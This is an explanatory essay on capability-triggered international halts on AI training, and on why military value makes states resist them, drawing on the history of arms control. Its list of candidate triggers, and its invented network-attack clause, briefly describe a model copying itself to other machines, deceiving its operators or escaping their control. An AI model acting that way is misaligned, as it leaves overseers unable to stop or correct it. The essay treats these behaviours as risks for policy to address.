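# Military and strategic value as an obstacle to capability-triggered AI halts

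## What a capability-triggered halt is

A capability-triggered halt is a proposed kind of international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Member states name in advance an ability that they would treat as a warning, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promise to stop training more powerful AI systems once a system turns out to have it. Until then, they can continue training. This ability is the *trigger capability*. It becomes a *capability trigger* when a test or real-world event shows that a system has it and the agreement obliges the parties to stop or limit further training. The *halt* is the agreed stop, for a fixed or open period, in training AI systems beyond a stated level.

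No agreement to halt AI training exists as of December 2026. The US and China have opened talks on AI risk, which are to cover testing practices and alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has committed to slowing development, and President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve US leadership.

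A halt triggered by a new ability begins only after somebody owns a system that has it. Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody writes the abilities in by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the behaviour emerges from an automated process, and that no one can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. Developers therefore learn what a model can do mostly by testing it once it exists. By then the model is a file, and whoever holds a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to make.

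The case for waiting anyway is largely political. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI will become, or how soon, may still agree on what would change their minds.

### The four parts

Any agreement on a capability-triggered halt has to specify which capability triggers it, what test or event shows that a system has that capability, what duty follows, and who must carry it out.

Defining the capability that triggers a halt is harder than it sounds. "Cyber attack" is too broad, since it covers everything from drafting a fraudulent email to shutting down a power grid. The drafters have to specify the task, how much human help the model may receive, the strength of the defences it faces, and the success rate that counts, such as one attempt in a hundred or one in two.

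Then somebody has to show that a model has the ability. In a test, evaluators give the model a prepared task in a closed environment, such as a copy of a company's network, and record whether it succeeds. A test can miss an ability because the evaluators gave the model poor tools or too little time, or because the developer did not want to find it. A real event can also show the ability, such as an intrusion that investigators trace to an AI system. Events are harder to overlook, but by then the damage is done, and the investigators still have to convince a suspicious foreign government that an AI system caused it.

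Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the condition for loosening a limit on AI development, but two of his criteria apply just as well to the condition for imposing one. *Accuracy* is how well the condition captures the real level of risk, and *verifiability* is whether everyone can see, on evidence they all trust, that the condition holds. He expects the two to conflict. As a hypothetical example, a score of 80% on a published set of hacking exercises is easy to check but may be a poor measure of risk. "A model able to cause a catastrophe" describes the worry exactly, but two governments could argue for years about whether a model met that condition. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting a loosening condition, whatever its purpose. The same companies would presumably try to avoid meeting a condition that triggers a limit.

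A narrow duty to halt forbids new training runs larger than the one that produced the model. A wide one also covers further training of that model, its release, and research aimed at its successor. The duty also needs an end, for which drafters have few precedents. Finke reviewed nine international agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a single state leaving early. He recommends that an agreement limiting computing power last for a fixed period. The parties would found a new organisation at the start, and when the period ended, that organisation would specify the conditions for proceeding safely.

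AI companies already apply such triggers to themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the practice to the AI summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that require them to act when a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by pausing its release or tightening security around it. Unlike a party to a treaty, which can usually withdraw but cannot change the terms alone, a company can rewrite its own framework if it dislikes the result.

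States take on the duty by signing, then bind their companies through domestic law. Which states sign affects how long a pause can last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Whether the duty also covers the AI work of armed forces and intelligence services is a separate and contentious choice.

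### Compute caps and bans on a use

The best-known alternative is a fixed cap on computing power, which forbids training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP), whatever the resulting model can do. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. By their figures, the upper limit is below what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

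A cap is practical because inspectors can enforce it without knowing anything about the model. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Scher and colleagues would confine any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to monitored sites. Inspectors might then detect a violation before anyone finished training the forbidden model.

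Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set their limit low. Finke adds that a cap would not stop progress even if it were below the scale of current training, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues accept this too, so they would also restrict research, which is much harder to police than data centers.

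A capability trigger needs no proxy, but it comes late, and *The Closing Window* (2026) explains why that makes a halt much harder to enforce. As long as no catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors can ignore the day-to-day running of existing models. Once one exists, they also have to monitor how models are used, looking for forbidden work such as weapons development, and they have to include even small clusters that could run the dangerous model. Containment on those terms might be prohibitively difficult, and never training the model would be far easier. This is probably the most serious technical objection to capability triggers. The obvious fix is to set the trigger at an ability some way short of the dangerous one, but that brings back the guesswork, because somebody has to judge how many steps lie between the two.

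A ban on a particular use, by contrast, forbids an act without restricting the model. The longest-running attempt concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not adopt binding rules. Even a strict ban of this kind would let a state build and keep a model that can pick targets by itself, as long as a human controlled the shooting, so the state could break the ban with a single order.

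Most national practice regulates how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governance in those jurisdictions mostly targets use, and that rules aimed at capabilities are concentrated in the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. Negotiators would therefore struggle to find national practice to build on in the areas where the potential harm is most severe.

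### Candidate triggers

Seven abilities come up most often as possible triggers:

- Help with biological or chemical weapons means that a model gives people enough guidance to make and release an agent that they could not have managed without it.
- Cyber attack means that a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks with little or no human help.
- Automated AI research means that a model does the work of the people who build AI, so that each generation of models speeds up the next.
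- Self-replication means that a model copies its own weights to other machines and keeps itself running there.
- Deception or loss of control means that a model misleads its operators, or acts against their intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse.
- Mass persuasion means that a model shifts the beliefs or votes of large numbers of people.
- Strategic planning means that a model draws up military or political plans as good as, or better than, those of experienced human staffs.

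Support for these is uneven. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for internationally agreed limits, reports that its workshops converged on six areas. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists them as mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list does not explicitly name automated AI research, self-replication or strategic planning. Yet automated research is one of the main concerns for Scher and colleagues, who want development to stop before AI can take over the work of improving AI. They fear that the resulting feedback loop could produce AI far more capable than humans within months or a few years.

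### The obstacle

Drafters pick a trigger capability because it is dangerous, and the danger it poses to other people is often what makes it useful to a state. A capability's *military value* is what it adds to a state's power to attack, defend, spy or deter, compared with the best substitute the state already has. A compute cap may slow several weapons without singling any out, but a capability trigger has to name specific capabilities, and some of them will be ones that a defence ministry has been trying to buy. The overlap between dangerous and militarily valuable capabilities is only partial, since militaries don't want a model that ignores orders.

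Take an invented clause: "no further training once a model completes a network attack unaided."

A safety official in a government testing institute would probably welcome a clause that requires a halt once a model can break into a network unaided. A thief who stole the model could use it to do the same, and so could the model itself if it escaped its operators' control. Its successor will be better at it. Stopping gives hospitals, banks and power companies time to repair their systems. She would want the drafting to make clear whether "unaided" still applies if a person chose the target, and whether a break-in on a practice network counts or only one on a real network. She would also want the clause to take effect early, on the weakest evidence the parties would accept.

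Suppose two rival states have agreed to a halt clause, and one is some months ahead in AI. Officials in the leading state's defence ministry see a tool that can enter an adversary's networks without trained operators, who are always in short supply, and can search their own networks for holes before the adversary finds them. The clause would stop them from improving the tool as soon as it worked. A halt would also freeze their lead, which might appeal to them, but only if the other side really stopped.

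The ministry in the trailing state objects for a different reason. Its rival's model reaches the threshold first, and the clause then stops training on both sides. The invented wording forbids further training but not use, so the rival may keep running the model it already has, while the trailing state has no equivalent and has promised not to make one. Its officials could reasonably conclude that the clause locks in their inferiority, and so might refuse to sign it or keep training in secret.

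Real events already provide the background to such a clause. On 4 December 2026, The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026) relayed a New York Times report, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were likely behind intrusions into US government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, and had used an advanced AI hacking tool. This is one side's attribution, reported second-hand, but a safety official could still cite it as a reason to stop. Two weeks earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had drawn the opposite conclusion from attacks of this kind. He said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

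## How military value shapes a state's willingness to accept limits

Governments have faced the same choice over other weapons for well over a century. Each would like to keep a useful weapon and take it away from its rivals, but no rival will agree to that, so in practice either both have it or neither does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examine attempts to limit weapons, from ancient rules against poison to the missile treaties of the Cold War, to find out why some of them held. They note that states usually compete in arms without any limits.

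Their model has two halves. *Desirability* is whether states want a limit, and *feasibility* is whether they could keep to it.

### Wanting a limit and keeping to it

The desirability of a limit depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against what Scharre and Lamberth call its perceived horribleness. Value is high if the weapon is effective, does something no other weapon can, or decides battles. Horribleness includes cruel wounds and indiscriminate killing, but also instability, as when a weapon gives each side a reason to strike first. Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most, because states want their own security above all. By this reasoning, bullets that leave glass in the body were easy to give up. They are no better at stopping a soldier than ordinary bullets, but the wounds are worse because surgeons can't find the glass on an X-ray.

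A limit can fail even when every state wants it. States need to be clear about what they have forbidden, and "no gas" worked better than rules that let bombers attack some towns and not others. They also need to be able to comply. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. This left the submarine vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships, and Germany's early attempts to comply did not last. Each state also needs some way to see what the others are doing, through satellites, spies or inspectors (who may also learn things the host would rather hide). Finally, a limit is more likely to hold when it depends on the agreement of fewer states.

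Strength on one of these conditions can make up for weakness on another. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had very complicated rules, yet several worked for years. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and limiting what each side built in peacetime, not what it did in battle. A halt on AI training would also restrict what states build in peacetime, and it might need only two signatories at first.

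### Two other accounts

Scharre and Lamberth drew partly on the work of the legal scholar Watts. His *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) identifies six traits of weapons that make states accept or resist regulation. He thinks effectiveness may be the most important, and divides it into access, the ability to reach previously unreachable enemies, and dominance, the ability to win wars. Incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers show the importance of access. They cause terrible suffering and campaigners have tried hard to outlaw them, but they remain lawful against soldiers, largely because few other weapons can reach dug-in defenders.

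His other five traits are deployment, medical compatibility, notoriety, novelty and disruptiveness. Armies that already have a weapon in service resist a ban, though they may accept rules on its use. They also tend to keep weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat. Public disgust, which campaigners can cultivate, makes regulation easier. Novelty has sometimes made regulation easier and sometimes harder. Disruptiveness is the threat that a weapon poses to whoever is currently dominant.

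Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, was concerned with outright bans and listed eight factors:

- whether the weapon causes needless suffering
- whether it is inherently indiscriminate
- whether it is ineffective
- whether other weapons can do the same job
- whether the ban is narrow and clear
- whether earlier rules already cover the weapon
- how much the public and campaign groups care
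- how many states join, and which ones

She is sceptical that needless suffering matters much to a ban's chances, because nearly every campaign alleges it and the allegation does little to help. It matters more whether armies have a substitute for the weapon. They could give up lasers that blind permanently because lasers that dazzle temporarily do much the same job.

Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all agree that useful weapons are hard to limit. Scharre and Lamberth say that Watts and Crootof both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. That slightly overstates Crootof's position. She observes that most failed bans targeted extremely effective weapons, but says in a note that she does not discuss the relative weight of her factors. Scharre and Lamberth also list verification, which Watts and Crootof, both legal scholars, do not. Watts looks almost entirely at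 the weapon itself, but concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more.

Scharre and Lamberth count a weapon's disruptiveness as a kind of horribleness, which gives states a reason to want a limit, whereas Watts counts it as an especially strong sign that a limit will fail. He argues that the powers trying to restrict a disruptive weapon are usually those whose existing advantage it threatens. His earliest example is the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, which never worked and which he reads as an effort to protect the supremacy of mounted nobles. Both views can be right, since states can want a limit and still fail to get one. Watts's point is the more worrying one for AI, because if the leading country proposed a halt, others could easily take it for an attempt to stay ahead.

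### Fear of retaliation in kind

A state that has accepted a limit must keep deciding whether to observe it. Scharre and Lamberth think armies in wartime are restrained mainly by *reciprocity*, the fear that the enemy will answer in kind. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, which forbids the use of gas in war, they declared that it would cease to bind them if others broke it. Early in the Second World War, on Scharre and Lamberth's account, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the Blitz followed.

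The political scientist James Morrow studied compliance with the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He split each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of his book in The New Rambler, he coded each side's compliance in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare."

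Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* found, more hopefully, that states complied better when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. But his earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that ratification affected only democracies' compliance. If the same held for AI, a Chinese signature would be weaker evidence of future compliance than an American one, and the United States would have to rely on what it could observe.

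By contrast, *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006), a study of interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. This is compatible with Morrow's result, because his effect is strongest when both sides have ratified, and the protection of civilians is only one of his nine areas. Together, the two studies suggest that one state's signature alone has little effect.

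It is uncertain how much of this applies to an AI halt. Soldiers know at once when they have been gassed, and their side can retaliate with gas. Secret AI training causes no casualties that would reveal it, and a state that discovered it could retaliate in kind only by resuming its own training, from some way behind.

### Why states kept the bomb and gave up gas

Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, causing greater suffering, more civilian deaths and lasting environmental damage. Yet most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth treat this as the best illustration of their model, arguing that the nuclear powers won't give up these weapons because they are uniquely effective. Watts also finds nuclear weapons more resistant to regulation than any others. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised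 that using them would generally violate the law of war, but it could not say definitively whether they were unlawful in themselves.

Scharre and Lamberth give poison gas as the main caveat to their own argument. Gas has some use on a battlefield, since even the threat of it forces the enemy to fight in protective gear, and soldiers in gas masks see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot badly. They write that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted, and they attribute the restraint to the suffering gas causes and the fear of retaliation in kind. The exceptions fit this explanation. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with gas, and Bashar al-Assad did not have to fear such a response when he gassed his own people.

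### Is military value more than hindsight?

Military value can help predict whether a weapons ban will hold only if it is assessed separately from the ban's outcome. If analysts infer that a weapon was of little use because its ban held, or that it was valuable because its ban failed, their theory will fit any outcome and so cannot predict one.

There are signs of this in how the three accounts treat gas. Watts says that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective, so the ban fits his theory easily. Crootof says they proved their utility in many situations, which makes the same ban an exception. Similarly, Scharre and Lamberth say in their 2022 paper that nuclear weapons give a decisive battlefield advantage, but in the later version they call them "uniquely politically effective". Both may be true. But none of the three accounts offers a way to measure military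 value, and if that value can be either military or political, it will fit almost any outcome.

The theory does better in cases where someone had judged the weapon's value beforehand. The United States gave up its biological weapons research after concluding that the weapons had limited military effectiveness, and the treaty banning them came later. Aircraft are a harder test because their military value was still uncertain in the early 1900s. The Hague peace conference of 1899 adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By the second conference, in 1907, no one had yet dropped a bomb from an aeroplane in war, but France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewing the ban. Watts lists France, Germany, Japan and Russia among the states that had joined the first ban and did not ratify the second.

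Britain, by contrast, refused to ratify the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, when some of its soldiers hoped such bombing might make up for a small army. By 1907 it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported renewing the ban. States therefore acted on military value before it was proven, as the theory predicts, but they acted on the value each expected for itself relative to its rivals. A promising weapon can also create support for a ban among states that expect it to be used against them.

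The rival explanation for why states accept limits on weapons is that they obey norms, shared ideas about how a decent state behaves. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that the ban on gas cannot be explained by gas being militarily useless. In his view, the prohibition survived mass violation in the First World War and grew stronger afterwards because the 1899 Hague conference had already set gas apart as a forbidden kind of weapon. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, although neither enemy had any, so fear of nuclear retaliation explains its restraint poorly.

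Defenders of the military-value theory can reply that Tannenwald's taboo restrains the use of nuclear weapons, not their possession. The nuclear powers built thousands more warheads while the taboo took hold. A halt on AI training restricts what a state may build, so for this purpose the nuclear taboo is a discouraging precedent. Chemical weapons are a more encouraging one. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes how the law on chemical weapons eventually grew into a taboo backed by inspectors, with a ban on production and possession. But the ban came only in 1993, nearly a century after the first Hague conference, and it covered a weapon that most armies had learned to do without.

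Norms are probably why states gave up poison gas more completely than its usefulness alone would explain. But norms have not yet led the major powers to give up a weapon they believe their security depends on.

### Limits agreed before a weapon's first use

Under a capability trigger, states accept a limit before any system has the capability. This worked in 1995, when states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness even though no army had used one in combat. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, apparently meant mainly to defeat optical sensors. A weapon is easier to give up when armies don't yet rely on it for defence and it has few supporters in the bureaucracy.

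It is hard to write limits on a weapon before anyone knows how it will turn out. The Hague delegates outlawed gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed. The drafters of the laser ban avoided this problem by forbidding lasers designed to blind, whatever their power. It is also hard to show the harm in advance. In 1899 the American delegate Alfred Mahan objected that no one could yet prove gas shells inhumane, since no one had developed them. Campaigners against blinding lasers met with similar indifference, and responded by comparing the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

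The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is young, governments could control it but don't know what needs controlling, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to control. An article published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (2019) discusses this dilemma for autonomous weapons. In a blog post on the same subject, Neil Renic argues that the best time to set limits is probably when people expect a battle-ready version very soon. By then the danger is believable, but armies don't yet depend on the weapon. For an AI trigger, this would mean signing when evaluators think the capability is perhaps one model generation away, though they may not be able to tell how close it is.

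Another argument for acting early is that even a failed limit gives later negotiators something to build on. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive bullets. In 1899 states extended the principle to bullets that expand on impact, which Britain was making at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, and insisted it needed for colonial wars. Britain gave way in 1907 because it was worried about its reputation, though some of its officers still wanted the bullet. The early rules on bombing failed in both world wars, but they preserved a standard that states returned to when they finally agreed rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977. This is a good reason to start work on AI agreements now, but a much weaker defence of any particular trigger, because a halt has to work the first time.

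### What this implies for an AI trigger

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a submarine. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to states agreeing on "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, and think limits on particular military uses are more realistic. They note that the treaties of the industrial age restricted weapons but never tried to stop the spread of the underlying chemistry or engines. A capability-triggered halt falls between a ban on AI and a limit on particular uses, because one capability triggers it but it applies to the whole technology. A defence ministry considering a halt will therefore weigh the value of the trigger capability and whatever else it expects from the next model.

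Limits are much harder to negotiate on a capability that lets a state do something it otherwise could not than on one that does existing work more cheaply. Substitutes can make limits easier to accept, as dazzling lasers did for the ban on blinding lasers. But if an AI halt leaves existing models in use, the best substitute for the next model is the one the leader already has.

A state's willingness to accept limits also depends on how far its armed forces already rely on the capability. Crootof judged a successful ban on autonomous weapons unlikely partly because states were already using them lawfully. Her examples include Aegis, a naval defence system in service with the United States, Japan and several other countries. Armed forces probably already rely heavily on hacking tools too, but probably not on models that copy themselves to other machines without permission, since no army has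 an obvious reason to field one.

The value of what a state would give up is the most uncertain factor. Lamberth and Scharre observe that governments unsure of a new technology's benefits may prefer to keep their options open. That uncertainty is greater for a halt than for a ban on a weapon, because the parties would forgo a successor model that nobody has trained or tested. Whether a government sees that model as an opportunity or a threat will depend heavily on who it expects to build it first, as it did for Britain in 1907.

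## What past arms agreements show about limiting valuable weapons

If military value largely decides which limits hold, the history of arms agreements should show it. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and judge the success of each. They count a limit as successful if it restrained how states developed, built, deployed or used a weapon, even if there were a few violations. Besides treaties, their list includes tacit restraint, such as the American and Soviet decisions in the 1980s to cancel their anti-satellite weapons programmes.

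The verdicts are short phrases, so grouping them takes some judgement. In the table below, "mostly successful" includes limits that they call generally or largely successful. It also includes the restraint over anti-satellite weapons, which they call successful but threatened, and the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, which armies no longer follow exactly but still respect in purpose.

| Type of limit | Cases | Successful | Mostly successful | Partly successful | Held for a time | Failed | Unknown |
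|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 16 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules on how to use a weapon | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ban on making or possessing | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on deployment | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap on numbers or deployment | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on spread to other states | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
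| Total | 44 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Excluding three ancient rules whose results are unknown, 26 of the 41 limits were successful or mostly successful. Five of the six outright failures were rules about using a weapon in war, and the sixth was a proposed ban on submarines that never took effect. Limits on what states make, own or deploy did much better, which is encouraging for a halt on AI training.

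The caps are less encouraging. They applied to battleships, missile defences, nuclear missiles, and the tanks and aircraft stationed in Europe, all of which great powers badly wanted. Three of the four had ended by the time Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022. They rated the fourth, a series of agreements on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as successful, but its last agreement, New START, expired in February 2026.

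The overall success rate is a poor guide to any new proposal's chances. The list leaves out most weapons, because they never faced a limit. Some of the successes required states to give up little, since no state was about to put weapons on the moon. The same two people judged the outcomes and proposed the theory that explains them.

### How often states agree to checks

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a larger database of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. In April 2026 it gathered about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students for two days to work out what the data implied for AI. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), sorts the agreements by how compliance is checked. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Some only let states raise concerns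 with each other, and others relied on states to report on themselves. The strictest group had independent verification. States made 17 such agreements in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The team defines the strictest group as agreements that give an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, a right of access. But its examples include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with their own satellites and other means. The figure of 17 is therefore probably a count of agreements with serious checking, whether or not an independent body did it.

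The team concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides are very vulnerable, and that this moment has passed. A count by decade can't establish this, because by 2000 states may already have covered most of the weapons they would allow to be inspected. Still, the long gap without new inspection agreements is worrying for an AI halt, which would need inspections of a kind nobody has tried.

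A second study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of checks and how far inspectors could go. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at 53.7. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, although germ weapons can be as deadly as almost anything on the list. The team attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other. Agreements among many states had weaker verification for equally dangerous weapons.

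But strict verification didn't make agreements last. New START replaced START and has since expired, and the United States left both the intermediate-range treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the fourth-highest scorer. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force.

Strict inspection requirements don't seem to deter states from ratifying treaties they have signed. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between the share of signatories that failed to ratify a treaty and its number of verification mechanisms, its provisions for disputes, or whether it was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, signatories were slightly more likely to ratify treaties with more verification mechanisms. But states would not have signed a treaty whose inspections they found intolerable, so the data can't show how many proposed agreements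 failed over inspections.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics matters more. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. They think delay in China comes from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. An AI halt would have to pass through both countries' processes.

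### Weapons that states could spare

Many of the successes involved weapons that armies hardly needed. The usual example is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which required armies to give up very little. The ban is part of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, so armies can still use lasers for other purposes, even if they sometimes blind someone. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would have some military value and that many armies could build them, and they attribute the ban's success partly to its narrowness.

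In the Seabed Treaty of 1971, states gave up only what they could spare. The Soviet Union wanted to demilitarise the ocean floor completely and open every installation there to inspection. The United States refused because this would have outlawed the sensors it used to watch for submarines and let Soviet inspectors into its other seabed installations. The two sides settled on banning nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed, where neither urgently wanted to place them.

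A weapon's value also depends on a state's enemies. From 1607 Japan's rulers let firearms production dwindle almost to nothing, and the country did without guns as a serious weapon of war for about 250 years. Japan had weak neighbours and almost no internal threats. In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun, but in 1543, at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one.

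### Caps on weapons that states prized

Great powers have also limited weapons they valued highly, though so far only for a time. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid a ruinous race in building warships. They fixed the tonnage of their largest ships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. The treaty had no inspections, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because states could watch each other's shipyards themselves. The limits did not cover cruisers, destroyers and submarines until a further treaty in 1930. Japan had long resented its smaller share, and in 1935 it announced that it would let the limits expire. They ended in 1936, after 14 years.

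The Cold War agreements followed a similar pattern. In 1972 the first SALT agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, reduced arsenals instead of only freezing them.

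These agreements had only two parties, or five in the naval case, and limited large objects that the other side could see. Negotiators sometimes limited the visible object even when it wasn't what worried them. Several Cold War treaties covered every missile in a class, nuclear or not, because allowing the same missile with a conventional warhead would have made compliance much harder to check. Most of the agreements also left each side with plenty of what it valued. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missile, but both sides could still deliver nuclear weapons from submarines, aircraft and longer-range launchers.

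It is harder to show that arms agreements require rough parity. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made strategic treaties only when they were already level, or when one had decided that it could not win and should lock in a smaller share. He points out that SALT II, START and New START set identical ceilings for both sides. Unequal limits are possible, since Japan accepted three ships for every five American ones under the naval treaty, but that inequality helped to end the treaty.

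Mahmood puts American AI laboratories six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He reports that American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate, hoping that China would then settle rather than face worse terms later. The history he recounts gives some support to this strategy, because a state that thinks it can't win may sign an agreement. It also suggests that the agreement would last only as long as the weaker side believed it couldn't win.

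Concerns about third countries did much to undo the Cold War arms agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, citing worries about North Korean and Iranian missiles. Russia complained from 2007 that the INF Treaty did not bind China. Russia later turned out to have tested missiles the treaty prohibited, and the treaty ended in 2019. An AI halt between the United States and China would face the same pressure once a third country's developers came close to catching up.

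The 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the biggest exception to this pattern. It has many members, even though its terms are openly unequal. Five states keep nuclear weapons, and the rest renounce them in exchange for access to civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Forecasters at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, and there are nine today. But the states that renounced nuclear weapons were giving up something expensive, difficult to build and often still hypothetical. The treaty did not require states that already had the weapons to give them up, whereas an AI halt would have to bind the leaders first.

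### Rules that broke down in war

Attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed under pressure. In both cases, states had tried to regulate the use of weapons they kept building.

Submarines could hardly obey the rule that they must surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, and Britain made this harder by arming merchant ships from 1913. Ministers told Parliament the guns were purely for defence, but the captains had orders to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany suspended surprise attacks on passenger ships after American protests in 1915, then declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain in 1917. States nonetheless reaffirmed the old rule in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to follow it on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but within weeks he was allowing exceptions. The United States, which had protested more loudly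 than anyone in the First World War, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

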